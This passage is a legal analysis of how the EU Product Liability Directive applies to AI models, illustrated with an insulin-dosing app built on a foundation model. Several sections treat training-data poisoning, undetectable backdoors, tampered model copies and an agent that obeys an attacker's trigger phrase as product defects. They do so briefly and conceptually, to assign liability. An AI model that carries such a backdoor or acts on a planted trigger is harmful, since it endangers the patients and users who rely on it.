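The Directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The original text applied the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and kept the 1985 directive for products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

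A directive is addressed to member states, so an injured person suing a private company must generally rely on national law rather than on the Directive itself. States cannot make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the Directive allows it, so national parliaments have little to decide on questions such as whether software is a product.

Germany passed its new product liability law before the deadline for implementing the Directive. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), the Bundestag, the German parliament, passed it on 8 October 2026, the date announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and the official gazette published it on 27 October. The law expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, and Nicolas calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

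In early 2026 the Dutch government introduced a bill to amend the Civil Code, with an explanatory memorandum (Tweede Kamer, *Memorie van toelichting*, 2026). Members of four parties in the lower house submitted questions about the bill, and the government answered them. On 30 November Welingelichte Kringen reported that the new rules would start on 9 December, but it is unclear whether both houses had approved the bill by then.

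Austria looks likely to transpose the Directive late. Januschewsky found that consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November and that parliament's website still showed no government bill on 4 December. The draft would entirely replace Austria's 1988 product liability act. Until parliament passes it, Austrian courts would have to interpret the 1988 act in line with the Directive as far as the act's wording permits. A person who loses compensation because of the delay may have a claim against the Austrian state, but that would require a second, more difficult lawsuit.

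### Models released before the start date

The applicable rules depend on when the product reached the market, not on when the accident happened. If software launched in 2025 injures someone in 2028, the 1985 rules still apply, and it remains uncertain under them whether software is a product. Those rules also contain no separate right to compensation for lost data.

AI products rarely stay the same for three years. Under recital 40, a product that is substantially modified, whether by an update or by an AI system's continued learning, counts as newly available on the market from the day of the change. A modification is substantial, roughly, if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and alters or increases the danger. Product safety law may set a more specific test for particular products.

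If the developer launches a hosted model in September 2026 and corrects a spelling mistake in the interface in February 2027, the model remains under the old rules. If it then replaces the weights in June 2027 and starts to offer the model for insulin dosing, which its risk assessment never considered, the new rules very probably apply from June. The liability period, normally ten years, also starts again.

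Routine retraining falls in between. After retraining, a model might answer most questions slightly better and one rare insulin question much worse. The developer could argue that it had always planned to improve the model and had assessed the risks, while the patient could reply that nobody had foreseen this particular change. Under the definition, the developer's own risk assessment may decide the matter, which gives developers a reason to describe future changes broadly.

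Under Recital 58, updates that fall short of a substantial modification do not affect the liability period of the original product. This weighs against a claimant's argument that each update is a new product with its own liability period because an update is itself software.

EU product law generally treats each physical item separately, so a toaster built in 2027 to a 2020 design is a new product. It is unclear whether a copy of a model downloaded in 2027 is also a new product, or whether the developer placed the model on the market only once, when it first released the file.

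The insulin app could involve both sets of rules. If the German firm launches it in January 2027, the app is a new product and the Directive applies to it. But the developer may have released the underlying model in 2025. The patient could argue that the app is the relevant product and the model is only a component of it. The developer could answer that its model reached the market before the new rules began. Article 2 does not clearly settle which of them is right.

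## Who must compensate the injured person in the EU

Once a court has found that a defective product caused a kind of harm the Directive covers, Article 8 lists who owes compensation. The list starts with the product's manufacturer and the manufacturer of a defective component, and ends with distributors. If either manufacturer is based outside the EU, certain firms inside the EU are liable alongside it.

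### The product's manufacturer and its suppliers

Article 4(10) defines "manufacturer" to include any firm that develops a product, has someone else make it, or puts its own name or trademark on it. A company that buys a finished insulin app from a contractor and sells it under its own logo is therefore the manufacturer. A hospital that builds a dosing tool for its own wards is also a manufacturer, because the definition includes those who make products for their own use. Public funding would not exempt the hospital, since the European Parliament and Council treat publicly funded services as having a business character.

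The manufacturer is also liable for harm that a defective component causes. Buick lost its case because it had not inspected the wheel, but under Article 8 the German firm would be liable for a faulty model no matter how thoroughly it had tested the model, unless one of the Directive's defences applied.

The component's manufacturer is also liable if the component was defective and made the product defective. If the German firm's own code confused two units of measurement, the app would be defective but the model would not, so the patient would have no claim against the model's developer. It is harder to say whether a model is defective when it answers medical questions badly but its developer never offered it for medical use.

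If both firms are liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, subject to any recourse between them. No contract between the two can reduce what the patient receives.

### Control over a hosted model

A firm is liable for a component only if the component was within the "manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a component is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer connects it to the product, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. The German firm's programmers wrote the code that sends patients' readings to the model, so the firm is liable for the model's defects, even though the model runs on the developer's computers and the firm cannot see or correct its weights.

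The definition also covers updates. The developer might replace the hosted model with a version that misjudges doses the old one got right. If the German firm accepted terms that let the developer update the model, it has probably consented to the change. Recital 50 describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company. The television's manufacturer is liable alongside the app's manufacturer, even for a defect that arises after the sale. The German firm could reduce this risk by paying for a fixed version of the model, if the developer offers one, and testing each new version before switching.

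The result changes if the patient makes the connection, for example by exporting readings from the app to a chatbot and following its advice. The German firm has made this possible by allowing exports but has not consented to it, so the patient would have to claim against the chatbot's manufacturer. Under recital 18, a firm consents if it presents another company's component as part of its own product. A button in the app labelled "our assistant" would probably count as consent, but a help page listing compatible chatbots would not.

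A manufacturer also keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates. It can often avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product's release, but not for one in software still within its control. The developer of a hosted model clearly keeps control, but it is unclear whether the developer of a model with downloadable weights does so by being able to publish a corrected version.

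### Manufacturers outside the EU

The American developer is itself liable, but a patient in Germany may find it difficult to sue a company in the US. Article 8(1)(c) therefore also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. If there is neither, the patient can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a company that provides at least two of four services (warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching) for goods it does not own.

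Most of these categories fit physical goods better than software. An importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. If a developer outside the EU sells access to European customers through its own website, it arguably places the product on the market itself, so there is no importer. A company that runs servers for a model does not package or dispatch it in the ordinary sense.

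The authorised representative is a more realistic defendant. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint one before placing a foundation model on the EU market, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that some open-source developers are exempt. The Directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to perform specified tasks for a manufacturer. A small consultancy that agreed to keep a developer's documents and answer letters from regulators might therefore owe the insulin patient full compensation. No court has ruled on this yet, but representatives have good reason to ask developers to promise to cover such claims.

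A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available, such as a cloud company that sells access to another firm's model. It is liable only if the patient cannot identify a liable firm in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. The same rule covers an online marketplace, but only if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, provides it. An app store that sells the German firm's app is unlikely to be liable, because the patient already knows whom to sue.

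### Fine-tuning as a substantial modification

A firm that only fine-tunes a model and passes it on may count as its manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), this applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Article 4(18) defines a modification as substantial if product safety law considers it so. If that law sets no threshold, the modification is substantial if it changes the product in an unforeseen way and creates a new, different or greater danger.

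A firm that fine-tunes a general model to recommend insulin doses gives the model a new purpose and creates a risk of overdose. That change is substantial unless the developer foresaw it in its risk assessment. Fine-tuning the same model to write letters in a hospital's house style hardly changes the danger.

The amount of fine-tuning is a poor guide to the danger. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, therefore propose considering the likely consequences of a change as well as the computing power used. They would usually treat giving a model new standing instructions or connecting it to a collection of documents as an insubstantial change, because the weights stay the same. They would generally say the same of light fine-tuning on well-chosen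 industrial data, but not of fine-tuning on data known to contain serious bias. A firm that trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one would create a new model. On that view, a developer whose model inherits a flaw from another model's answers could not claim to have merely modified an existing model.

Article 8(2) covers only modifications made "outside the manufacturer's control". Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer controls any modification it authorises or consents to, even a substantial one. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and many licences for downloadable weights expressly permit changes. If this counts as consent, Article 8(2) does not apply to the fine-tuner, and the developer cannot argue that the defect arose after it released the model.

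The developer would argue that it agreed to fine-tuning in general but not to the change that caused the injury. This argument is weak if the developer ran the fine-tuning on its own computers, and stronger if a stranger downloaded the weights. Either way, the fine-tuner may be a manufacturer, because it developed its own product or put its name on one.

The breadth of the developer's risk assessment also affects who is liable. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) makes a similar point about that Act, under which a provider can choose how broadly to define its first assessment, and this choice affects who must reassess the system after later changes. Under the Directive, a developer that never considered medical uses could more easily argue that a company that fine-tuned its model for medical use had created a new product. But a narrow assessment makes it more likely that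 the developer's own updates will count as substantial and restart its liability period.

### Flaws the modifier did not touch

Article 11(1)(g) protects a modifier who can prove that the defect relates to a part of the product the modification did not affect. The rule works well for repairs, such as when a workshop fits a new battery to an old electric bicycle, the brakes fail, and the workshop can show that it never touched them. An AI model has no comparable parts, because even fine-tuning that only adds weights can affect any of the model's answers.

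Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same tests on the original and the modified model. If the original also gives the harmful answer in a statistically significant number of cases, they would hold its provider responsible. If only the modified model gives it, they would hold the fine-tuner responsible, and if fine-tuning made an existing problem worse, both may be responsible. The tests are easier to run after an accident, because an expert then knows which blood sugar readings to enter. But the expert also needs the original model, which the developer may have switched off. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies.

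A fine-tuner may not satisfy Article 11(1)(g) even if tests clearly show that the defect existed before the fine-tuning. If the original model gave the wrong dose in 30% of trials and the fine-tuned one in 45%, for example, the fine-tuning plainly affected the defect. A fine-tuner whose model performed the same as the original would have a better argument.

The exemption would probably not help the German firm anyway, because it protects those who are liable as modifiers under Article 8(2), and the firm is liable as the manufacturer of its own app. The firm therefore owes the patient compensation even if the tests show that the error came entirely from the original model. For an app manufacturer, the comparison mainly helps determine whether the developer is also liable and who should ultimately bear the loss.

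### Providers under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes safety duties but does not itself provide compensation. Its main duties fall on the "provider", and it has separate rules on when a firm that changes somebody else's AI becomes one. Article 25 covers high-risk systems, which include some medical and recruitment systems. Another firm becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A firm can change the purpose without making any technical change. Schnurr gives the example of a company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

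The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under the current text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it must still give the new provider documents, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Under the Directive, by contrast, the developer remains liable for any defect in the model it supplied, even if a fine-tuner also becomes liable as a manufacturer. The developer's terms of use cannot limit what it owes the patient.

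The AI Act calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and treats changes to one differently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a firm that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the Act classifies the original as posing systemic risk.

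Few firms come near this threshold. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If cost is a fair measure of computation, typical fine-tuning uses less than a thirtieth of the computation that would make a firm a provider.

The Directive and the AI Act can therefore treat the same modification differently. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on a few thousand insulin cases and publishes it. The fine-tuning is far below the Commission's computation threshold, so the firm would not normally become a provider of the model under the AI Act, but it may well be a manufacturer under the Directive because it created a new danger. If another firm used half the original amount of computation to improve a model's Finnish, it would probably become a provider under the AI Act. But if the model was no more dangerous than before, the change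 would not be a substantial modification under the Directive's two-part test.

Hacker and Holweg argue that every new provider under the AI Act should also be a new manufacturer under the Directive. They reason that Article 4(18) refers to product safety law and that the AI Act is the most specific such law for AI, so its definition should apply. This is fairly convincing for high-risk systems, because the AI Act defines a substantial modification of one. The argument is weaker for foundation models, because the one-third threshold appears only in non-binding guidelines that, according to the European Commission, apply to no other EU law. Hacker and Holweg themselves think that computing power alone is an inadequate test.

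Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. If the German firm launches its app in January 2027, it will face strict liability before those duties apply.

A change can also cause harm without being substantial under either law. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another monitors patients on the ward, with less sensitive alarms for those scored as low-risk. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the manufacturer of the monitor tested it with the old scores, so the monitor may now miss a patient who is getting worse. If that manufacturer designed the monitor to use the scores, a patient could argue that the monitor is defective without proving a substantial modification. If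 the hospital connected the programs without the manufacturers' consent, the patient might have to argue that the hospital is the manufacturer of the combined system.

### Free and open models

A developer that gives its model away can avoid liability altogether only if the model falls under Article 2(2)'s exclusion of non-commercial free and open-source software. Recital 14 describes this as software with openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, modify and pass on. Supplying it is commercial if the developer charges a price or collects personal data for anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other software. Posting it on an open repository is not in itself commercial, so a university group that publishes a model and its code under a permissive licence is probably exempt.

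If the German firm builds that model into its app, the firm is liable for the model's defects under recital 15, but the university group is not. The firm chose the free component and earns money from it, and the legislators did not want to discourage research. The patient can sue only the firm, and may receive nothing if it goes bankrupt without insurance. Article 8(5) allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

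Many companies release model weights under licences with restrictions, such as banning commercial use or requiring very large companies to obtain separate permission. Such a release doesn't fit recital 14, because some people cannot use the model freely. The Commission's guidelines treat both restrictions as incompatible with an open-source licence under the AI Act. The guidelines don't apply to the Directive, but a court would probably reach the same conclusion.

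Even if a company releases model weights under an unrestricted licence, it must also have acted outside a commercial activity to be exempt. Free supply can still be commercial, so a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service probably does not qualify. It could argue that recital 14 mentions only prices and personal data as signs of commercial supply, but the claimant seems to have the better argument. A company laboratory that publishes a small experimental model unconnected to anything it sells has a stronger case for exemption. Developers that release weights but keep the training code secret face a further difficulty, because recital 14 refers to openly shared source code.

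According to the Commission, an open licence can exempt a developer from some of the AI Act's documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The Directive's exemption has no such limit, so it could cover even a very powerful model if a non-profit organisation released it freely.

### Outside attackers

Under Article 13(1), a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the liability of the manufacturer of a defective product. Someone who plants harmful documents in a model's training data shares the blame for a patient's resulting injury, but the developer would still owe the patient the full amount, even if the police identified the attacker. Recital 55 bases the rule on consumer protection and gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. An attacker may be anonymous or unable to pay, and the patient had no way of preventing the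 attack.

The product must still be defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A developer could argue that the public is not entitled to expect a model to withstand an exceptionally skilled attack.

The rule applies to careless third parties too. If a court decides that training data is not a component, the vendor of the medical records is a third party, and its original mistake does not reduce what the developer or the German firm owes the patient. A manufacturer may pay less, or nothing, if the patient was also at fault, for example by ignoring an update that would have corrected the dose.

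An attacker may also tamper with a copy after the developer has released the original. One of the malicious models found on Hugging Face in November 2026 used the name of Alibaba's Qwen. A firm that built that copy into its own product would be liable for harm from the hidden program, but Alibaba would not be liable if it neither made nor authorised the copy.

### Deployers and fault-based claims

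The clinic recommended the app but did not make, import or supply it, so the clinic is probably not among the parties liable under Article 8. It would become a manufacturer if it put its own name on the app, and might become a distributor if it sold the app to patients.

The patient might still argue under national law that the clinic was careless, for example because it kept recommending the app after two other patients had reported wrong doses. Hacker and Holweg compare this sort of claim with a 2013 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions and had to act once it knew of them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar standards to firms that adapt or deploy generative AI. They also argue that a breach of the AI Act could support a claim for damages in countries such as Germany, whose law allows claims for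 breach of rules that protect individuals.

In such a claim the patient generally has to prove that the clinic was at fault. Hacker and Holweg think this will be difficult, and sometimes impossible, for individuals when many firms contributed to a system. The AI Liability Directive would have eased that burden, and they think its withdrawal leaves a significant gap. The gap matters most when the product was safe. If the clinic gave children an app clearly meant only for adults, the app might not be defective, and the patient's whole case could depend on proving that the clinic was careless.

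### The parties in the insulin example

The table assumes that the new rules apply to both the app and the model, and that a court finds the app defective.

| Party | Position under the Directive | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the medical records | Doubtful, because training data may be neither a product nor a component | A court treats the records as a raw material |
| American developer | Liable for the whole loss if the model was itself defective | It released the model as free and open-source software, outside any commercial activity |
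| Developer's authorised representative in the EU | Probably liable alongside the developer | The developer never appointed one |
| German firm | Liable for the whole loss as the app's manufacturer | It proves one of the Directive's defences |
| App store | Not liable, because the patient can identify the German firm | It sells the app under its own name |
| Clinic | Probably not liable for recommending the app | It rebrands, supplies or substantially modifies the app |
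| Attacker, if someone planted the wrong records | Probably outside the Directive, but liable under national law | The attacker also supplied a defective product or component commercially |

The patient would probably sue the German firm first, because it is in the EU and the patient would not have to show which firm introduced the error. But the firm is small, and the damages for a serious injury could be more than it can pay. To recover the rest from the developer, the patient would also have to prove that the model itself was defective.

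## Proving a defect in the EU, and the defences

Under Article 10(1), the insulin patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Proving a defect and its effects could still be difficult, because the firms hold most of the evidence and understand it better. The Directive therefore lets the patient demand documents and requires courts to presume some facts in the patient's favour. The firms have a short list of defences available.

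### What counts as a defect

A product is defective under Article 7(1) if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under recital 30, this means the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, so how much this patient trusted the app makes no difference. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. People can expect more safety from an app that recommends insulin doses than from one that recommends films, because an overdose can kill.

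The German firm might show that its app recommends a safe dose 99.9% of the time and that doctors make more mistakes. The Directive does not say whether a court should compare an AI system with a person doing the same work. In any case, a good average is a weak answer to a claim by a patient with the rare pattern of readings, who may get a wrong dose every time.

Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the firm gains little by telling patients to check every dose with a doctor. It must also allow for predictable mistakes, such as a tired patient entering a reading in the wrong unit.

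Recital 32 deals with products that learn. The public may expect a manufacturer to design software that does not become dangerous, so a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Many models do not learn after release, since their weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them. The developer of such a model would gain little by arguing that this part of the recital does not apply, because a model that recommends a dangerous dose can fail the test in Article 7(1) whether or not it learned to do so after release.

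A security weakness can also make a product defective, for example if the product does not meet a cybersecurity requirement that matters for safety. An agent that runs an attacker's command whenever it reads a certain phrase is less safe than it appears, even before anyone uses the phrase. Where the law sets no specific requirement, a court will have to decide how much resistance to attack the public can expect.

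Expectations also change over time. A court normally judges a product by the expectations at its release, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the relevant date is when that control ends. A developer that still hosts a 2027 model in 2030 may therefore have to meet the expectations of 2030. A better version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective, but the patient could use it as evidence by showing that it gives a safe dose for the same readings.

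### One bad pacemaker and the rest of the series

Sometimes a claimant can show that a type of product is dangerous but not that their own unit was faulty. The Court of Justice considered this problem under the 1985 directive in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13). In 2005 a manufacturer warned doctors that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers could degrade. According to Hunton & Williams' *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015), the degradation could drain the battery early and stop the device without warning.

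Two German patients had their pacemakers replaced, and their insurer sought to recover the cost from Boston Scientific. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* reports expert evidence that this model was 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail early. The company argued that nobody had established whether these two pacemakers were defective. In 2015 the Court ruled that such proof was unnecessary. If products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify any one of them as defective. The manufacturer also had to pay for replacement surgery if it was necessary to overcome the defect.

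Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling extends. Hunton & Williams, a law firm that advises manufacturers, objected that the ruling's wording could apply to any product. If a design fault made 1% of home thermostats inaccurate, every thermostat of that model might count as defective. Bergkamp (2015), one of the firm's lawyers, also criticised the Court in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* for avoiding the difficult issues. In *Defective Products*, West (2015) read the ruling as limited to products with special functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage.

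Recital 30 of the new Directive gives West some support, because it introduces the rule using life-sustaining medical devices as the example. It also refers to a series in which one product has "already proven to be defective", which seems to require more than the potential defect in the Court's ruling. An insulin-dosing app has a good chance of qualifying even on the narrow reading, because its users depend on insulin and an error can kill them.

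Whether or not all copies of the same weights count as one series, a claimant hardly needs a special rule to show that they share a defect. Pacemakers from one factory differ slightly, so some fail and others do not, but copies of a weights file are identical, and anyone can confirm this by comparing their hashes. If an expert proves that one copy has learned a dangerous dose, every other copy has learned it too.

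The rule is more useful when a model's answers vary. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same readings might produce a safe dose one day and a dangerous one the next. Under the rule, the German firm could not escape a finding of defect just by showing that its app gave a safe answer in a courtroom test. The patient would still need evidence that they had received a dangerous dose.

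However, products that use identical weights are not always identical. A travel chatbot and a dosing app may use the same model, but the public expects different things of them, and standing instructions and other settings also affect their answers. A series is probably best defined as one version of the app running one version of the model. A fine-tuned model has different weights, so the claimant should test it separately, although a defect in the original model is a good reason to look for the same defect in the fine-tuned one.

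Treating a whole series as defective does not entitle every user to compensation, because each claimant must still have suffered a kind of damage that the Directive covers. For example, if the faulty model controls implanted insulin pumps and an update corrects it, patients probably cannot claim for surgery to replace the pumps. The Court took a similar approach in *Boston Scientific* to some defibrillators for which the manufacturer had only advised doctors to deactivate a magnetic switch. It left the German court to decide whether that was enough or whether the patients needed new devices.

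### Getting evidence from the firms

Article 9 allows the patient to ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A screenshot of the recommended dose, a hospital record and a doctor's statement that the dose was wrong would probably be enough. The patient could then ask for the app's logs, complaints from other patients and the app's test results for unusual readings.

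The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. A request for the developer's entire training data would probably fail, but one for its records on insulin dosing might succeed. If these include trade secrets, the court can restrict access to them. Under Recital 42, the defendant may also have to create a new document by compiling or classifying its evidence. The recital does not clearly oblige the developer to run new experiments on the model.

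The supply chain also makes evidence harder to obtain, because a defendant must disclose only what is at its disposal. The German firm can hand over its own tests but not the developer's training records. Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a patient who sues only the German firm may never see those records. Suing the developer as well would solve this, if the patient can present a plausible claim that the model itself was defective.

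The German firm can also ask for disclosure of evidence it needs for its defence, such as the patient's glucose readings and an insulin pen's record of how much they injected.

This is a large change for some countries. The law firm Reed Smith's survey of national legislation, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), reports that the Belgian government acknowledges that Article 9 goes beyond Belgium's existing rules on producing documents. It also warns companies that many EU states do not protect the legal communications of in-house lawyers, so the patient might obtain an internal email about a known dosing error.

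### Three ways to obtain a presumption of defect

In three situations, Article 10(2) requires the court to presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. One is when the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer has test results for the patient's readings and refuses to produce them, the court must presume that the model was defective. The presumption is less certain to apply if the developer deleted the results years earlier, because they are no longer at its disposal.

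Another is that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An app that recommends 60 units of insulin instead of six has obviously malfunctioned. If it recommends eight, doctors might disagree about whether the dose was wrong. Contamination often produces these less obvious errors, because a model that learns from plausible but wrong records tends to give plausible but wrong answers.

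The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The patient does not have to show that the breach made the product dangerous. For example, if the law required the German firm to test its app on unusual readings and the firm did not, it would have to prove that the app was safe anyway. Breaking a rule about invoices or advertising would not trigger the presumption, because such rules are not intended to prevent overdoses.

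### What the AI Act's postponement takes away

Breaches of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could give rise to many such presumptions. These duties include managing risks, keeping logs, and using training data that is as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. A claimant who found wrong dosing records in the training data might rely on a breach of the last duty.

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in eight high-risk categories. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is August 2028. The duties for the eight categories are unchanged, but nobody can breach them until they apply.

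Suppose that in spring 2027 a contaminated system ranks an emergency call too low and an ambulance arrives late. Such systems belong to one of the eight categories. The injured caller could not yet obtain a presumption from the AI Act's rules on training data or from its logging duty, although recital 46 specifically mentions products that lack legally required logging. Without a log, the caller may also be unable to show how the system ranked the call.

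The insulin patient loses less because software that calculates insulin doses is normally a medical device, and the EU's device regulation already applies and requires a clinical evaluation. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), guidance from national regulators, confirms that medical devices containing AI can fall under both that regulation and the AI Act. If the German firm skipped the clinical evaluation, the patient could still obtain a presumption. But the device regulation was not written with training data in mind, so a firm might follow it carefully and still sell a contaminated model.

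The loss may also continue after the new dates, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A system launched in 2027 could remain exempt for years, even though the Directive applies to it from the start.

The EU did not delay its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Mills notes that these have applied since 2 August 2026. A breach would rarely help a claim for physical injury, because knowing that a dose came from an AI system does not make the dose correct.

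### Linking the defect to the injury

A claimant who proves that the app was defective must still prove that the defect caused the harm, and diabetic patients can have dangerously low blood sugar for other reasons, such as skipping a meal, exercising hard or injecting the wrong amount of insulin. Article 10(3) requires the court to presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. Under Recital 47, courts should rely mainly on similar cases when deciding what is typical.

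An app that recommends too much insulin typically causes low blood sugar, so the patient should benefit from this presumption. The German firm could rebut it with data from the insulin pen showing that the patient ignored the app and injected a different amount. The patient would find it harder to link the wrong dose to a disease that developed years later.

### When proof is too difficult

Article 10(4) covers cases in which the patient still cannot prove the defect or its causal role after disclosure. If proof is excessively difficult, in particular because the case is technically complex, the patient only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as one source of complexity, as well as cases in which the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The patient has to argue that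 proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove that difficulty.

The German firm might reply that the insulin case is not especially difficult, since anyone can enter the readings and check the dose. If that works, the patient can prove the defect in the ordinary way and does not need Article 10(4). The rule helps more if the developer has switched off the old model, or if a backdoor with an unknown trigger caused the harm. With a backdoor, the claimant might have only a record of one strange action and evidence that nobody had asked for it. Whether this makes a defect "likely" would depend on how well the claimant could exclude other explanations, such as stolen login details.

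How much the rule helps claimants depends on the country. German civil courts normally require the judge to be convinced of a disputed fact, so a test of likelihood helps significantly there. It helps less where a claimant only has to show that a fact is more probable than not. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The Directive does not expressly allow the less demanding wording, and the courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

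### Showing which component failed

In a claim against the German firm, the patient only has to prove that the app was defective and doesn't have to show which component caused the error. The Texas court in *Ledesma*, by contrast, expected the claimant to identify a specific defect.

To hold the developer liable too, the patient must trace the defect to the model. If tests on the original model are impossible or inconclusive, the patient can probably also rely on Article 10(4) against the developer, because the article refers to a defective "product" and a model that counts as software is itself a product.

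A court might then presume that both the model and the German firm's own work were defective, although only one of them introduced the error. Each firm could try to rebut the presumption, and if neither succeeded, both would owe the patient the full amount. This is hard on whichever firm did nothing wrong, but the firms are better placed than the patient to find out what happened.

None of the presumptions settles whether the medical records are a product or a component, so the vendor may still escape liability.

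### Defects that arose after release

A manufacturer can avoid liability under Article 11(1)(c) if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence helps the maker of a sound bicycle that a workshop later damages, but it rarely applies to contaminated training data. The wrong records were in the data before the developer released the model, so the defect existed from the start, even if nobody entered the rare readings for two years. The same is true of a backdoor whose trigger appears long after release.

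Some contamination arrives later, for example when a developer retrains a hosted model on new data. Article 11(2) then removes the defence if the defect is due to software or a related service within the manufacturer's control. If the German firm's app consults a live table of reference doses and someone corrupts the table, the firm remains liable because it arranged for the app to use the table.

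Article 11(2) also covers a missing update that the product needed to stay safe. Suppose that in 2028 researchers discover a new way to attack the app. The Directive does not oblige the German firm to release an update, but if the firm could have released one and did not, it cannot defend itself by showing that the app met the expectations of 2027.

The defence is most useful to a developer that no longer controls its model, as may happen when a stranger downloads safe weights and fine-tunes them on dangerous medical advice.

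### The integrator's design or instructions

Article 11(1)(f) gives a component manufacturer a defence if the finished product is defective because of that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions to the component manufacturer. Suppose the German firm supplies a dataset of doses and pays the developer to fine-tune the model on it. If the error is in the dataset, the developer has a good defence because it followed the firm's instructions.

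In the original example, the developer bought the bad records and trained the model before the German firm became a customer, so no instruction from the firm caused the error. The developer might instead blame the firm for designing the app without a maximum dose. That argument is weaker, because the missing limit did not cause the model's mistake, even though a limit would have contained it.

The developer could argue more convincingly that nobody should build a dosing app on a general-purpose model. If its documentation clearly excluded medical dosing, a court might attribute the defect to the German firm's decision to ignore that exclusion. If the developer advertised the model to health companies, the argument would probably fail. The Directive does not specify what happens when a bad component and a bad design both contribute. If courts excused the developer in every such case, it would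 rarely be liable, because almost any product could have had one more safeguard.

### Defects that nobody could discover

Under Article 11(1)(e), the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, not to what the manufacturer actually knew. A small firm therefore cannot invoke the defence by arguing that it has no machine-learning experts. A detection method published in an obscure journal may well count as accessible, but one that a rival laboratory keeps secret arguably does not.

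The defence does not fit the insulin example, because enough tests with unusual readings would have revealed the error. The article's criterion is whether discovery was possible, not whether it was cheap. The defence also does not fit planted documents that produce a harmful answer if ordinary testing could reveal that answer, even when the documents look innocent.

It is much less clear whether the defence covers a backdoor that no known method can find. The manufacturer can argue that the test in the article is whether "the defectiveness" could be discovered, and knowing that backdoors exist does not help anyone find this one. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected in any realistic amount of time. The defence would seem to have little purpose if it did not cover a defect that nobody could find.

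The claimant can answer that the defence covers unknown dangers, such as a drug side effect that no scientist had imagined, and that backdoors in AI models are a known danger. A developer that sells a model despite this knowledge has accepted the risk and can insure against it, while the patient knew nothing about it.

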